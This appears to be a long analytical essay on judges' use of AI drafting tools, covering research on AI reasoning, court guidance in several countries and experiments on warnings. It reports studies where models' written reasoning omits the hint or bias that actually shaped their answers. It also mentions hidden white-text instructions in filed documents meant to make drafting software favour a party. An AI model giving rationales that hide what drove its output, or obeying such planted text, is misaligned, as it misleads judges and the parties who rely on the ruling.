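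In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses. The reason given in one response was that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of a place in the southern. With the names swapped, the same argument leads to yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The reason given in one of those was that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks sensible when read alone.

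The share of pairs that met all three conditions ranged from 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers collected many more responses from eight of the more consistent models, about three quarters of the suspect pairs still qualified. They acknowledge that swapping the names may instead change which facts a model retrieves, in which case the answer does follow from those facts. But they found traces of the lean inside the models before the reasoning began.

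Developers have since replaced all these models, and two pairs in 4,834 is very few. A more serious limit for courts is that the method only works when there is a contradiction to find. Two drafts can reach opposite rulings on a contested motion without disagreeing about any fact, so a hidden lean towards granting would be much harder to detect. Suttle and Lillis noticed a cruder problem in their 24,000 trials of models deciding split appeals, where a model's reasoning occasionally favoured one party but its last line named the other as the winner.

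In later work, researchers have mostly put a suggested answer, or hint, in the question and checked whether the model's text acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its working and in none of its final answers. Two other models mentioned it in about 98 percent of their working but only 3 to 5 percent of their answers. These rates are rough because they come from keyword searches, and the study's overall measure of faithfulness was 70 percent by one method and 83 percent by another. Still, the gap between working and answer is large, and a judge who receives only a finished draft is reading the equivalent of the answer.

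*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges how researchers score tests of whether a model's reasoning is faithful. A typical hint tells the model that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, the usual method counts its reasoning as unfaithful. The paper argues that reasoning can omit the hint and still be faithful. Similarly, a judge's opinion might omit the colleague's remark that set her thinking, yet the steps it gives could still be the ones that convinced her. The experiments used small models, but this argument doesn't depend on model size.

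Whether the rationale describes the model's actual workings matters a great deal if the judge treats it as a sign that the tool has considered the case properly, because the text might have looked just as thorough if something irrelevant had decided the outcome. It makes no difference if she treats the rationale as an argument and tests its steps against the file and the law.

### The case for judging only the text

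Opinions that judges write themselves might well fail these tests too. Schauer describes the view of the legal realists, an American school of thought, that judges often see the right outcome in a flash and look for supporting law afterwards. Someone who rejects that view can still accept a milder one, that opinions present a judge's choices as if earlier cases had compelled them, which Schauer calls "almost certainly the conventional wisdom". If nobody expects an opinion to report how the judge actually reached the decision, it seems unfair to expect a draft to report how the model produced it. The public can examine the argument instead. The builder's lawyer can attack it, an appeals court can reject it and law professors can criticize it, all without knowing what produced it.

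Judges could also use drafting tools to give reasons to people who now get none. Most legal arguments in the United States take place before a single trial judge ruling on a motion, and according to Schauer the overwhelming majority of those rulings come without reasons. A litigant who would otherwise have heard only "granted" is better off with five clear pages of reasons, even if software wrote them.

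I think this is right about the text, and it shows that a good argument doesn't become a bad one because a model wrote it. But it does less to justify a judge who signs without reading. On Schwartzman's definition, a statement is sincere if the speaker intends to make it and believes it. If a judge reads a model's argument, tests it and comes to believe it, her order is sincere. But she can't believe paragraph 12 if she doesn't know what is in it. Her real ground for signing is something like "the tool is usually right", which the order doesn't mention. The builder could refute every paragraph on appeal without addressing the ground on which he lost. Schwartzman defends sincerity because nobody can scrutinise a judge's grounds if she publishes different ones.

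Sincerity is a weaker duty than candour, which would also require the judge to volunteer information. *Judicial Sincerity* concludes that sincere reasons are enough for legitimate judging. On this account, a judge who believed every word of an AI draft would not have to mention the software, though the parties may have other reasons for wanting to know. Some theorists reject even a duty of sincerity, for instance because judges who sit together sometimes have to compromise on an opinion. Krotoszynski (2022) takes the opposite view in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, arguing that constitutional doctrines which reflect sincere reasons constrain judges effectively. He contrasts these doctrines with makeweights, which are arguments that judges include to fill out a case.

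### When either result will write

Even a judge who decides first and justifies later, as the realists described, can fail to find a justification. Oldfather quotes Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, who wrote that reasoning that seemed sound in the head "may seem half-baked when written down". Posner thought judges who don't write miss this chance to find flaws in their reasoning.

A language model rarely fails to produce an argument for the side it is given. The models that acted as advocates for Suttle and Lillis produced 1,200 arguments, 600 for each side. This isn't surprising, since hard cases have arguments on both sides. But a skilled lawyer used to need hours to produce each argument, and the effort required gave a judge some information about which result was easier to defend.

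Suppose an undecided judge picks one result and asks a law clerk to try to write an order supporting it. The clerk can produce a convincing order 95 percent of the time if the result is right and 50 percent of the time if it is wrong. If the order is convincing, the judge can be about 66 percent confident in the result (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50)). If a model could produce a convincing order 99 percent of the time for a right result and 95 percent of the time for a wrong one, a convincing order from the model should leave her only 51 percent confident. If the model chose the result itself and has a good record, its choice is some evidence that the result is right, but the quality of the prose adds almost none.

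*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues against routine use of these systems, partly because their fluent text encourages lawyers and judges to accept invented material, though citation checks are reducing that danger.

Some people go further and say that judges must write their own reasons. Slaw's *The Danger of AI in Decision Writing* takes this position, citing the memoir of Beverley McLachlin, a former chief justice of Canada, who called writing judgments the essence of judging. But McLachlin also wrote the Supreme Court's judgment in Cojocaru, which upheld the validity of a mostly copied ruling, so she evidently didn't think that judging a case requires writing the reasons oneself.

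Oldfather reviewed the psychological evidence and concluded that writing usually improves a decision or leaves it no worse. But when a decision depends on weighing many facts in ways that are hard to put into words, having to justify it can make it worse. Most of this research comes from laboratory tasks far from the law. English judges traditionally gave their reasons aloud and largely unprepared, and by 2008 American judges had already become more likely to edit a clerk's opinion than to write one. A rule that reasons count only if the judge composed them would rule out a lot of respectable judicial work.

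What the judge loses also depends on when the AI is used. Lord Justice Birss finishes a judgment before he uploads it, so he has already tested his view by writing it out, and Law360 reports that he hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would be a step too far. A British tax judge, Judge McNall, used AI to summarise documents for a 2025 decision. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he thought the case suited this because it was a request for documents that he could decide on the papers, with no hearing and no witnesses whose credibility he had to judge. The same reasons could apply to the motion over the builder's emails. But a bad summary can do more damage when the judge has only the papers than it would after a hearing.

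Some courts keep AI out of the writing of reasons. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, as saying that it does not currently use AI to decide cases or prepare reasons. In Quebec, a court set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because the arbitrator had written the reasons with AI help. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that the court worried about invented references and thought a program's rigid logic was at odds with exercising discretion. The worry about references is sound unless someone checks every one. The objection to rigid logic fits older rule-based programs better than language models, which have the different problem that they will produce arguments for almost any conclusion.

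### One motion, two drafts

The earlier example had two drafts of the ruling on the builder's emails, one granting the motion and one denying it. Suppose the law lets a judge refuse a party's request for documents it already has, and the homeowner's lawyer got the emails from the roofing supplier.

| | Draft that grants | Draft that denies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | May the builder withhold emails about why the roof leaked? | Must the builder hand over emails that the homeowner's lawyer already has? |
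| Rule for later cases | Relevant documents must be produced, even if the other side may have copies | Nobody has to produce what the other side already has |
| Hardest point to answer | Page forty says the lawyer has the emails | The supplier's set may be incomplete |

Before the judge can adopt either draft's reasons as her own, she has to find out what the supplier handed over. At page forty of the opposition, she finds a letter from the supplier listing 140 emails from March to June, but the homeowner's request covers January to June. The homeowner's lawyer says in the reply that the January and February emails are missing, and nothing in the file contradicts this. So the builder should produce only the emails from those two months. Neither draft reached that result, though each contains half of the argument for it.

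She also has to decide how broad a rule to accept. The rule in the first draft would make the next builder search for documents that the other side already has. The rule in the second would let a party refuse to produce anything by asserting that the other side probably has it. She might prefer to require a party who relies on duplication to show which documents the other side holds. If she does, lawyers will quote that rule to her in later cases, and she should be content for them to do so.

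Once a judge has found the facts and chosen the rule, she can have the software write every word of the order. The order will still be hers, because the result depends on those decisions. If she had instead signed the software's first draft after changing a few adjectives, she would have decided less, even though she would have written more of the text.

### The simulated-judgments proposal

In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues discuss "simulated judgments", in which language models go beyond research and administration to help produce the judicial opinion, while the human judge "retains ultimate epistemic control and responsibility". They sort the objections into technical, epistemic, procedural and legitimacy concerns, and ask which set real limits on AI-assisted judging and which a court could meet through oversight and better design.

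That division of the problem is sensible, and some of the concerns seem easy to sort. Invented citations are a technical fault that checking can mostly remove. Secrecy is a procedural fault that a court can cure by showing the parties the draft. The epistemic concern is much harder to resolve, and whether the proposal resolves it depends on what "epistemic control" requires.

I would read the proposal to mean that the judge has worked out what the ruling depends on and formed her own view of it, as the judge did with the supplier's letter, because only then does she have the understanding that makes the reasons hers. The proposal could also mean that she has the last word on what the opinion says, but she already has that, as does a judge who signs thirty drafts in a morning without opening a file. Or it could mean that she can check anything she likes, with links to the record and a tool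 that generates opposing arguments on request. That is better, but she might never check.

If epistemic control means that the judge has formed her own view from the file, the proposal is defensible but saves less time. Suppose a file takes two hours to read and an order takes one hour to write. The software saves the hour of writing and perhaps some of the reading, if good links help her find the relevant pages. It could save nearly all three hours if epistemic control meant only having the last word. A court that expects a judge with a drafting tool to get through three times as many motions has in practice chosen that weaker meaning, regardless of its official policy.

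The proposal's other condition, that the judge take responsibility, adds little. A judge can accept full responsibility for an order she doesn't understand, just as a minister can resign over a mistake made by her department.

### Tests of ownership

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that an advisory committee of the New York courts says a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgement. A judge who is given a finished draft therefore needs some way to tell whether she has delegated only the drafting or the judgement as well.

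The obvious test is whether the judge can defend the result without looking at the draft. Suppose the builder's lawyer asks at the hearing why his client must search for emails that the other side has. The draft grants the motion without addressing this point, so the judge can answer if she worked through the motion herself but not if she only read the draft. The questions have to go beyond the draft, because otherwise she could pass by remembering what it said.

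Even then, defending a result doesn't prove that she decided it. Lawyers routinely defend positions they don't hold, and a clever judge could improvise a defense. Asking what would have changed her mind reveals more. In the example, she can say that she would have denied the motion if the supplier's letter had listed emails from January onwards. A judge who adopted the result because the tool proposed it could say only that she would have denied the motion if the tool had proposed that.

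Schauer's point about commitment suggests also testing whether the judge would apply the same rule with the parties reversed. If a builder next month demands a homeowner's emails and already has most of them, she should be ready to reach the matching result. If she hesitates, she either doesn't accept the rule or hadn't noticed that she was making one.

The judge should also be able to say where the best draft for the other side goes wrong. This does the most to restore the discipline that writing reasons used to impose. A model makes it too easy to show that a result can be supported in writing, so the judge must instead explain why one written result is better than another.

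No judge can pass these tests by studying the draft alone. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. That may be too strict where the losing side sees the draft in time to answer it, but the judge then has to listen to the answer and look at page forty herself.

The tests are too demanding for an order that gives a lawyer another week to file a brief. Many judges would also fail them on drafts their clerks wrote, which seems a good reason to apply them to clerks' drafts in contested cases as well. Whether a clerk or a model wrote the draft, the judge can ask herself these questions in a few minutes. The builder sees only the signed order and can't tell whether she did.

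## What do courts and laws now require?

Few rules require a judge to leave any record of how she reached an order. With such a record, the builder might learn whether his judge considered the motion. Most of what courts have adopted on AI is advice from senior judges to their colleagues, and the binding rules often don't cover the ruling itself.

*Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a written policy by December 15, 2025. The policy must cover use by court staff "for any purpose" but use by judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) repeats this exclusion in its own policy. When a judge decides a case, a separate advisory text called Standard 10.80 applies, and all five of its points begin with "should". A research attorney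 who drafts a tentative ruling with AI must therefore take reasonable steps to verify it, while the judge who signs it is only advised to do so.

All federal judges and staff also received interim guidance from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts on July 31, 2025. Neals and Wingate had already issued their faulty orders by then. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the Administrative Office (2025) described the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions". Federal rulemakers have published one proposed rule on AI for comment, Rule 707, but it concerns machine-generated evidence that parties want to use at trial. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's most prominent AI rulemaking project.

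Brazil and the European Union have gone further, with binding rules that cover the judge's own work.

### Banned tasks

Almost everywhere, the basic rule is that AI may not decide cases. One of the newest versions is the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), the statement bars AI from determining outcomes and from displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. China's Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not take the judge's place however advanced it becomes, and that its output is for reference only. In *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Pakistan's Supreme Court also allowed AI to assist judges but not to replace them. Margaret Satterthwaite,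 the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report that people should have access to a human judge.

A rule that forbids software from deciding cases is hard to break, because a judge who signs drafts unread has still legally decided the cases and can deny that the software did. A ban restricts more if it names particular tasks that a judge may not hand over to software.

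Quebec's courts say in joint guidelines dated August 31, 2026 (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*) that judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any of the analysis in their reasons. A judge who asks AI for a draft ruling on the builder's emails goes against the guidelines by asking, even if she then reads the whole file and rewrites every line.

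That makes a breach easy to define, but the guidelines are less clear about how much a breach matters. One passage says judges must not use AI for these purposes, yet the list appears under the heading "uses not recommended". The courts' press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), also calls the guidelines recommendations.

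Some of the permitted uses are also hard to separate from the banned ones. A judge may ask for a "strictly descriptive" summary of a document. The guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible and is reserved for the judge. But any summary leaves something out. If a one-page summary of the builder's opposition omits page forty, the software has in effect treated that page as irrelevant, even though every sentence in the summary only reports what the builder's lawyer wrote.

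Judges may also use AI to correct the language of texts they have written. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, reads this as permission to polish a text after the judge has worked out the reasoning. But the guidelines exclude draft judgments, so Lord Justice Birss would breach them if he sat in Quebec and checked an unpublished judgment with a chatbot. The difference is probably about confidentiality. Birss uses the English judiciary's secure system, while Quebec's judges don't yet have an approved one. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* has, however, set terms for a pilot.

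In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains that the courts listed prohibitions without telling judges how to use AI properly. His complaint is a little unfair, since the guidelines name several permitted uses and include an eight-step checklist. Their only guidance on drafting, however, is that judges shouldn't use AI for it.

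Brazil's National Council of Justice took a different approach in Resolution 615 of 2025, which sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some of them. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom served on the working group for Brazil's rules on generative AI, compare the scheme to the EU's AI Act. The resolution classifies using AI to reach a conclusion about how the law applies to particular facts as high-risk. Help with drafting judicial decisions is low-risk, provided that the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. A draft that grants the motion against the builder seems to fall into both categories. The low-risk label fits if the judge decided to grant the motion before she asked for the draft, and the high-risk label fits if she asked the software what to do, but the draft might look the same in both cases.

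### Verification

Under all the guidance described here, judges should check what AI produces. American federal judges should review and independently verify all of it. California's standard also covers material that other people prepare for the judge, which would include a clerk's memo. Quebec's guidelines give the most specific method, which is to check the output against the judge's own notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision.

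The clearest breach is citing an invented case, which anyone can expose by trying to look it up, but the check has to be independent of the AI tool. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes a South African appeal application that cited nine cases, only two of which existed. As an experiment, the judge typed one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which replied, wrongly on both counts, that the case was real and relevant. The judgment dates from January 2025, and a current model that can search a legal database would probably do better. Still, a judge who asks the drafting tool whether its own draft is correct has not done the checking that Quebec or the federal guidance calls for.

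A judge could satisfy most of these duties by checking every citation in the draft on the builder's emails, without reaching page forty. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) goes further than the rest by stating that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A judge in England who signed the same draft after checking only its citations would breach this guidance.

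The guidance lists summarising large bodies of text among the tasks that AI may usefully do, and it doesn't specify how much of a very long file the judge has to read. The reading requirement is compatible with using a summary to decide where to start, but it is hard to reconcile with using one to save most of the reading time.

Both the English and the Quebec texts also warn about instructions hidden in documents that the parties file. For example, a lawyer could add white text on a white background telling the software to favour the client. The judge wouldn't see it, and checking the draft's citations might not reveal the problem, because the cases could all be real. Quebec's judges should therefore check the content, origin and format of a party's document before giving it to an AI tool. This is sensible, but it requires technical help that many judges don't have.

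Junior staff caused the errors in the Neals and Wingate orders, yet courts have written far more rules for lawyers than for their own clerks. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* counted 21 Canadian courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants. Only three reported in its survey that they had rules on how law clerks may use the tools. The English guidance also covers clerks and other support staff, and says judges should discuss with staff any AI the staff use.

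### Disclosure

Judges rarely have to tell the parties that they used AI. In England they are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. American federal guidance recommends that judges consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom, and California's standard advises them to consider disclosure for anything they provide to the public. Quebec's guidelines impose no duty either, but include a checklist for judges to consider whether a "hypothetical" disclosure of their AI use would damage public confidence. As Lee points out, lawyers therefore have to discover AI use for themselves, usually from a citation that doesn't check out.

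Witnesses and experts may soon face stricter rules than judges. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, recommended that they declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). There is a fair argument for treating judges differently. A witness statement is supposed to contain the witness's own recollection, so its origin affects its value as evidence, whereas the builder can test a judge's legal argument without knowing who wrote it. But he has no way to check whether the judge looked at his opposition, and he would at least have a reason to ask if he knew that software had summarised it.

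One South African judge disclosed using AI without waiting for a rule. Mawson reports that the country's draft policy on judicial AI was still unfinished in October 2026. In Absa Bank v Masina, a dispute over a repossessed Mercedes, the borrower said the bank had ignored some of his payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile his records with the bank's, included the result in the judgment and wrote, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate." The disclosure was valuable because it showed the borrower exactly which part of the judgment to check, but it came in the judgment that ruled against him. Under Quebec's guidelines the judge probably shouldn't have used AI at all, because the payments were the contested facts.

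In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a Cartagena judge's decision on health care for an autistic child, which included the questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers. The court found no breach of due process, mainly because the judge had reached and justified his decision before consulting the tool. It also set out principles for other judges, including transparency, verification and human control, and told the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines.

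The order of events mattered in the Colombian case, and the court could examine it only because the judge had included his exchange with ChatGPT in his own ruling. Without that disclosure, nobody would have had a case to bring. A judge who reads the court's ruling could reasonably conclude that disclosure is required, but she might also notice that it invites a challenge.

Under Brazil's resolution, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to say so in the decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The builder in Brazil might therefore never learn that software wrote the order, though an auditor could.

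### Human oversight

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets stricter requirements for uses of AI that could do more harm. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A tool that drafts rulings closely fits that description.

The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments or helping staff communicate with each other. A general exception also covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. If a draft ruling counted as preparatory merely because the judge decides afterwards, almost nothing would remain on the Act's list of high-risk systems, since everything that assists a judge comes before her decision.

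The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A court that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

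A supplier would breach the Act if it gave judges no way to reject a draft, and a court would breach it if it left the review to someone with no training. But a judge who has read the warning about automation bias and signs the next draft without reading it has not obviously breached the Act. Awareness of the bias is a low standard, since even training in how to evaluate AI output didn't protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from faulty advice.

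The word "support" might prove more useful, because it could include giving judges enough time for oversight. A court that bought a drafting tool and then tripled its judges' caseloads would struggle to show that it had supported their oversight. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on its intended use. The maker of an ordinary chatbot did not intend it for courts, so the maker's duties may not apply when a clerk uses it on a phone to summarise a brief. A court that adapted the same chatbot for judicial work could take on those duties itself.

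The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for systems on this list, so the oversight duties are still a year away. A ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits has applied since February 2025. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

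Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that judges in England and Wales may use only approved AI tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. A central steering group assesses new products and uses before they can go ahead. The judiciary has also run pilots that tested, among other things, how much human checking the tools need. These controls could keep bad tools out of the courts, but they can't ensure that judges read the drafts an approved tool produces.

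China's 2022 opinion lets users refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. It also encourages courts to develop warnings for judgments that deviate from the usual result in similar cases. A judge there can override the software, but doing so might trigger an alert to her supervisors.

### A right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them and that they think harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court, as the user of the system, must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The delay to 2027 covers the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems, but this right is in another chapter. On a literal reading, the right may have applied since August 2026,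 though it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the classification takes effect.

If the builder could use this right, a court that ignored his request would be in breach. But the court could answer that the software prepared a draft, that the judge reviewed and approved it, and that the main element was the relevance of the emails. He would learn that software wrote the draft, which most guidance doesn't require judges to disclose, but not whether the judge spent two hours on the file or thirty seconds on the last page.

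An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may matter to courts even though a judge always signs, because in December 2023 the EU Court of Justice took a broad view of what counts as a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

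The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, loan applicants would have no one to get an explanation from. SCHUFA would owe none because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. The builder has a similar problem when the court's administrators and the software company both reply that judges must review every draft.

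In a 2025 case about another credit-scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can ask for an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A bare formula isn't enough, but it may help to show how different data would have changed the result. (An American defendant who objected to the secrecy of his COMPAS score lost in State v. Loomis in 2016.)

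SCHUFA is hard to apply to judges for several reasons. The case was about a private contract, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Utah judges rejected most of the release recommendations they saw, so they would hardly count as drawing strongly on them. Criminal courts mostly come under a separate EU directive on personal data, which has its own rule on automated decisions. The GDPR also lets national law authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards, and it bars data protection authorities from supervising courts when the courts act judicially. Finally, the GDPR protects personal data about individuals, and a draft order about a building company's emails may involve very little of it.

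Even without these obstacles, someone would have to establish how heavily a judge relies on a tool. The obvious evidence is how often she adopts its drafts, but a high rate could reflect either deference or well-founded agreement.

### Personal responsibility and the rulings courts have set aside

Under the English guidance, judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". Under Quebec's guidelines, a judge also can't attribute an error to the tool. Mawson quotes a South African judge, Ingrid Opperman, as saying that responsibility for accuracy "in all respects rests with the author". These statements remove an excuse, but a judge can't really breach them, because they settle who is responsible for a mistake after somebody has found it.

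Courts have begun to undo decisions that contain serious mistakes. On April 22, 2026, Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in a contract dispute over residential care. According to *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), a summary by the law firm BLG, the arbitrator had relied on legal commentary and court decisions that did not exist. Justice Martin Sheehan found that these sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and concluded that he had in effect delegated the decision to an AI tool.

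Sheehan did not ban AI, and held that neither drafting with it nor citing a wrong reference automatically invalidates an award. The decisive factors here were the central role of the invented cases and the likely damage to the parties' confidence. He applied the same principle to law clerks and arbitrators' secretaries, who may help, but the decision-maker must remain responsible for the drafting. If the tool had found real cases that supported the same result, the losing side would have had little basis for a challenge, even if the arbitrator had thought no harder about the decision.

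At least one court has also set aside a judge's ruling for this reason. In October 2025 an appeals court in Chubut, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction and ordered a new trial because the trial judge's written reasons still contained a chatbot's remark that a section was ready to copy and paste. The English guidance lists a similar slip, a leftover prompt or refusal message, among the signs that a litigant has used AI.

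In June 2025, in Shahid v. Esaam, the Court of Appeals in the US state of Georgia vacated a divorce order that relied on cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order, probably with AI, and the trial judge had signed it without checking the cases it cited. The judge herself may never have used an AI tool.

All three decisions were set aside because of something visible in their text. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail the test in Cojocaru, the Canadian copying case. That seems optimistic, because the losing side there could prove the copying and the court still presumed that the judge had done his job. A litigant facing an AI-drafted judgment with no visible flaws, in a province where judges needn't disclose AI use, would have far less evidence to rebut that presumption. Lee reports that a Quebec judge's decision also contained invented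 cases, which a newspaper revealed.

### Could any of these rules catch the judge who didn't read?

Suppose the judge signs the draft on the builder's emails without opening the file. Every citation is real, but the order ignores page forty.

| Rule | What might expose her | Would it work here? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on AI reasoning or drafting | Her history of prompts | Only if someone may inspect it |
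| Duty to verify the output | A false quotation or invented case | No, the citations are sound |
| Duty to read the documents | An argument the order ignores | Sometimes, on appeal |
| Disclosure to the parties | A statement that AI wrote the draft | No, but it may prompt questions |
| Automatic internal record | A log of AI use | Perhaps, with a log of the file |
| Right to an explanation | An account of the tool's role | Probably not |
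| Personal responsibility | Nothing | No |

The builder knows about page forty, so his best hope is to point out on appeal that the order ignores the argument there. This would show that the order is wrong or incomplete, but not that the judge failed to read the page. A judge who had read it and thought it unimportant might have written the same order, and an appeals court would normally presume that she had read it.

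An auditor could use a log to tell the two judges apart. If the court's system recorded both the AI draft and each time the judge opened the builder's opposition, the auditor might find that she had signed forty orders without opening a single opposition. Brazil's rule requires a record of the AI draft, but not necessarily of which documents the judge opened. This method would miss a judge who opens a document without reading it. It would also give whoever holds the logs considerable power over judges, who are supposed to be independent of the people who run the courts.

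Quebec's checklist includes a less intrusive check on whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as the starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier work. A dated note reading "grant for January and February only, because the supplier's letter starts in March" would be good evidence that she had thought about the motion before the software influenced her. But the checklist is optional and has no legal force, and nothing in the guidelines would let the builder see the note.

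## Which safeguards change what the human decides?

Researchers have run unusually direct tests of written warnings to judges, because one court prescribed what a warning must contain. In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, which came from a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use these scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

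Any report containing a score must also carry a warning with five points:

- The company keeps its formula secret.
- Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- The tool needs constant monitoring, because populations change.

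### Two tests of warnings

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The study used fifty real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

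Only a much stronger treatment, which combined feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings, clearly reduced how often participants followed the advice. However, the advice they rejected was more often the good advice.

The warnings may have had little deference to reduce. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw the prediction of a program that was right 68 percent of the time, and could then change their answers. The program's advice had only a small effect. People followed it more only when the researchers paid them to follow it, not when they earned money for accuracy or learned after each case whether the advice had been right.

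Warnings worked better, though not reliably, in a simulated medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students and online participants to classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one type. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the first experiment, some people read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80 percent were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

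| Experiment | What people read | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes with it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

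The percentages cover only the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The general warning nearly halved mistakes in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. In the two experiments combined, while the AI was on, people made mistakes on about 24 percent of these samples with the warning and about 32 percent without it. In the third experiment, more than 80 percent of those who used the AI said they had noticed its errors, and on average they estimated its error rate quite accurately. They still made about eight times as many of these mistakes as people working alone, so ignorance of the AI's errors wasn't the main problem.

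The two tasks differ most in what people can do when they doubt the AI. A person who doubts its label on a tissue sample can look at the cells and will nearly always get the answer right. With a reoffending score, people have nothing better to turn to, so a warning makes them less sure of the scores without helping them identify the wrong ones. A draft ruling falls in between, because the judge can check it against the file, but doing so takes hours.

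Warnings and training are the two inexpensive remedies. "One draft in ten is wrong" may be a better warning than "90 percent accurate", but judges who see the same notice on every draft will probably stop reading it. The JudgeGPT trial showed that training increased use, but not whether it reduced deference.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

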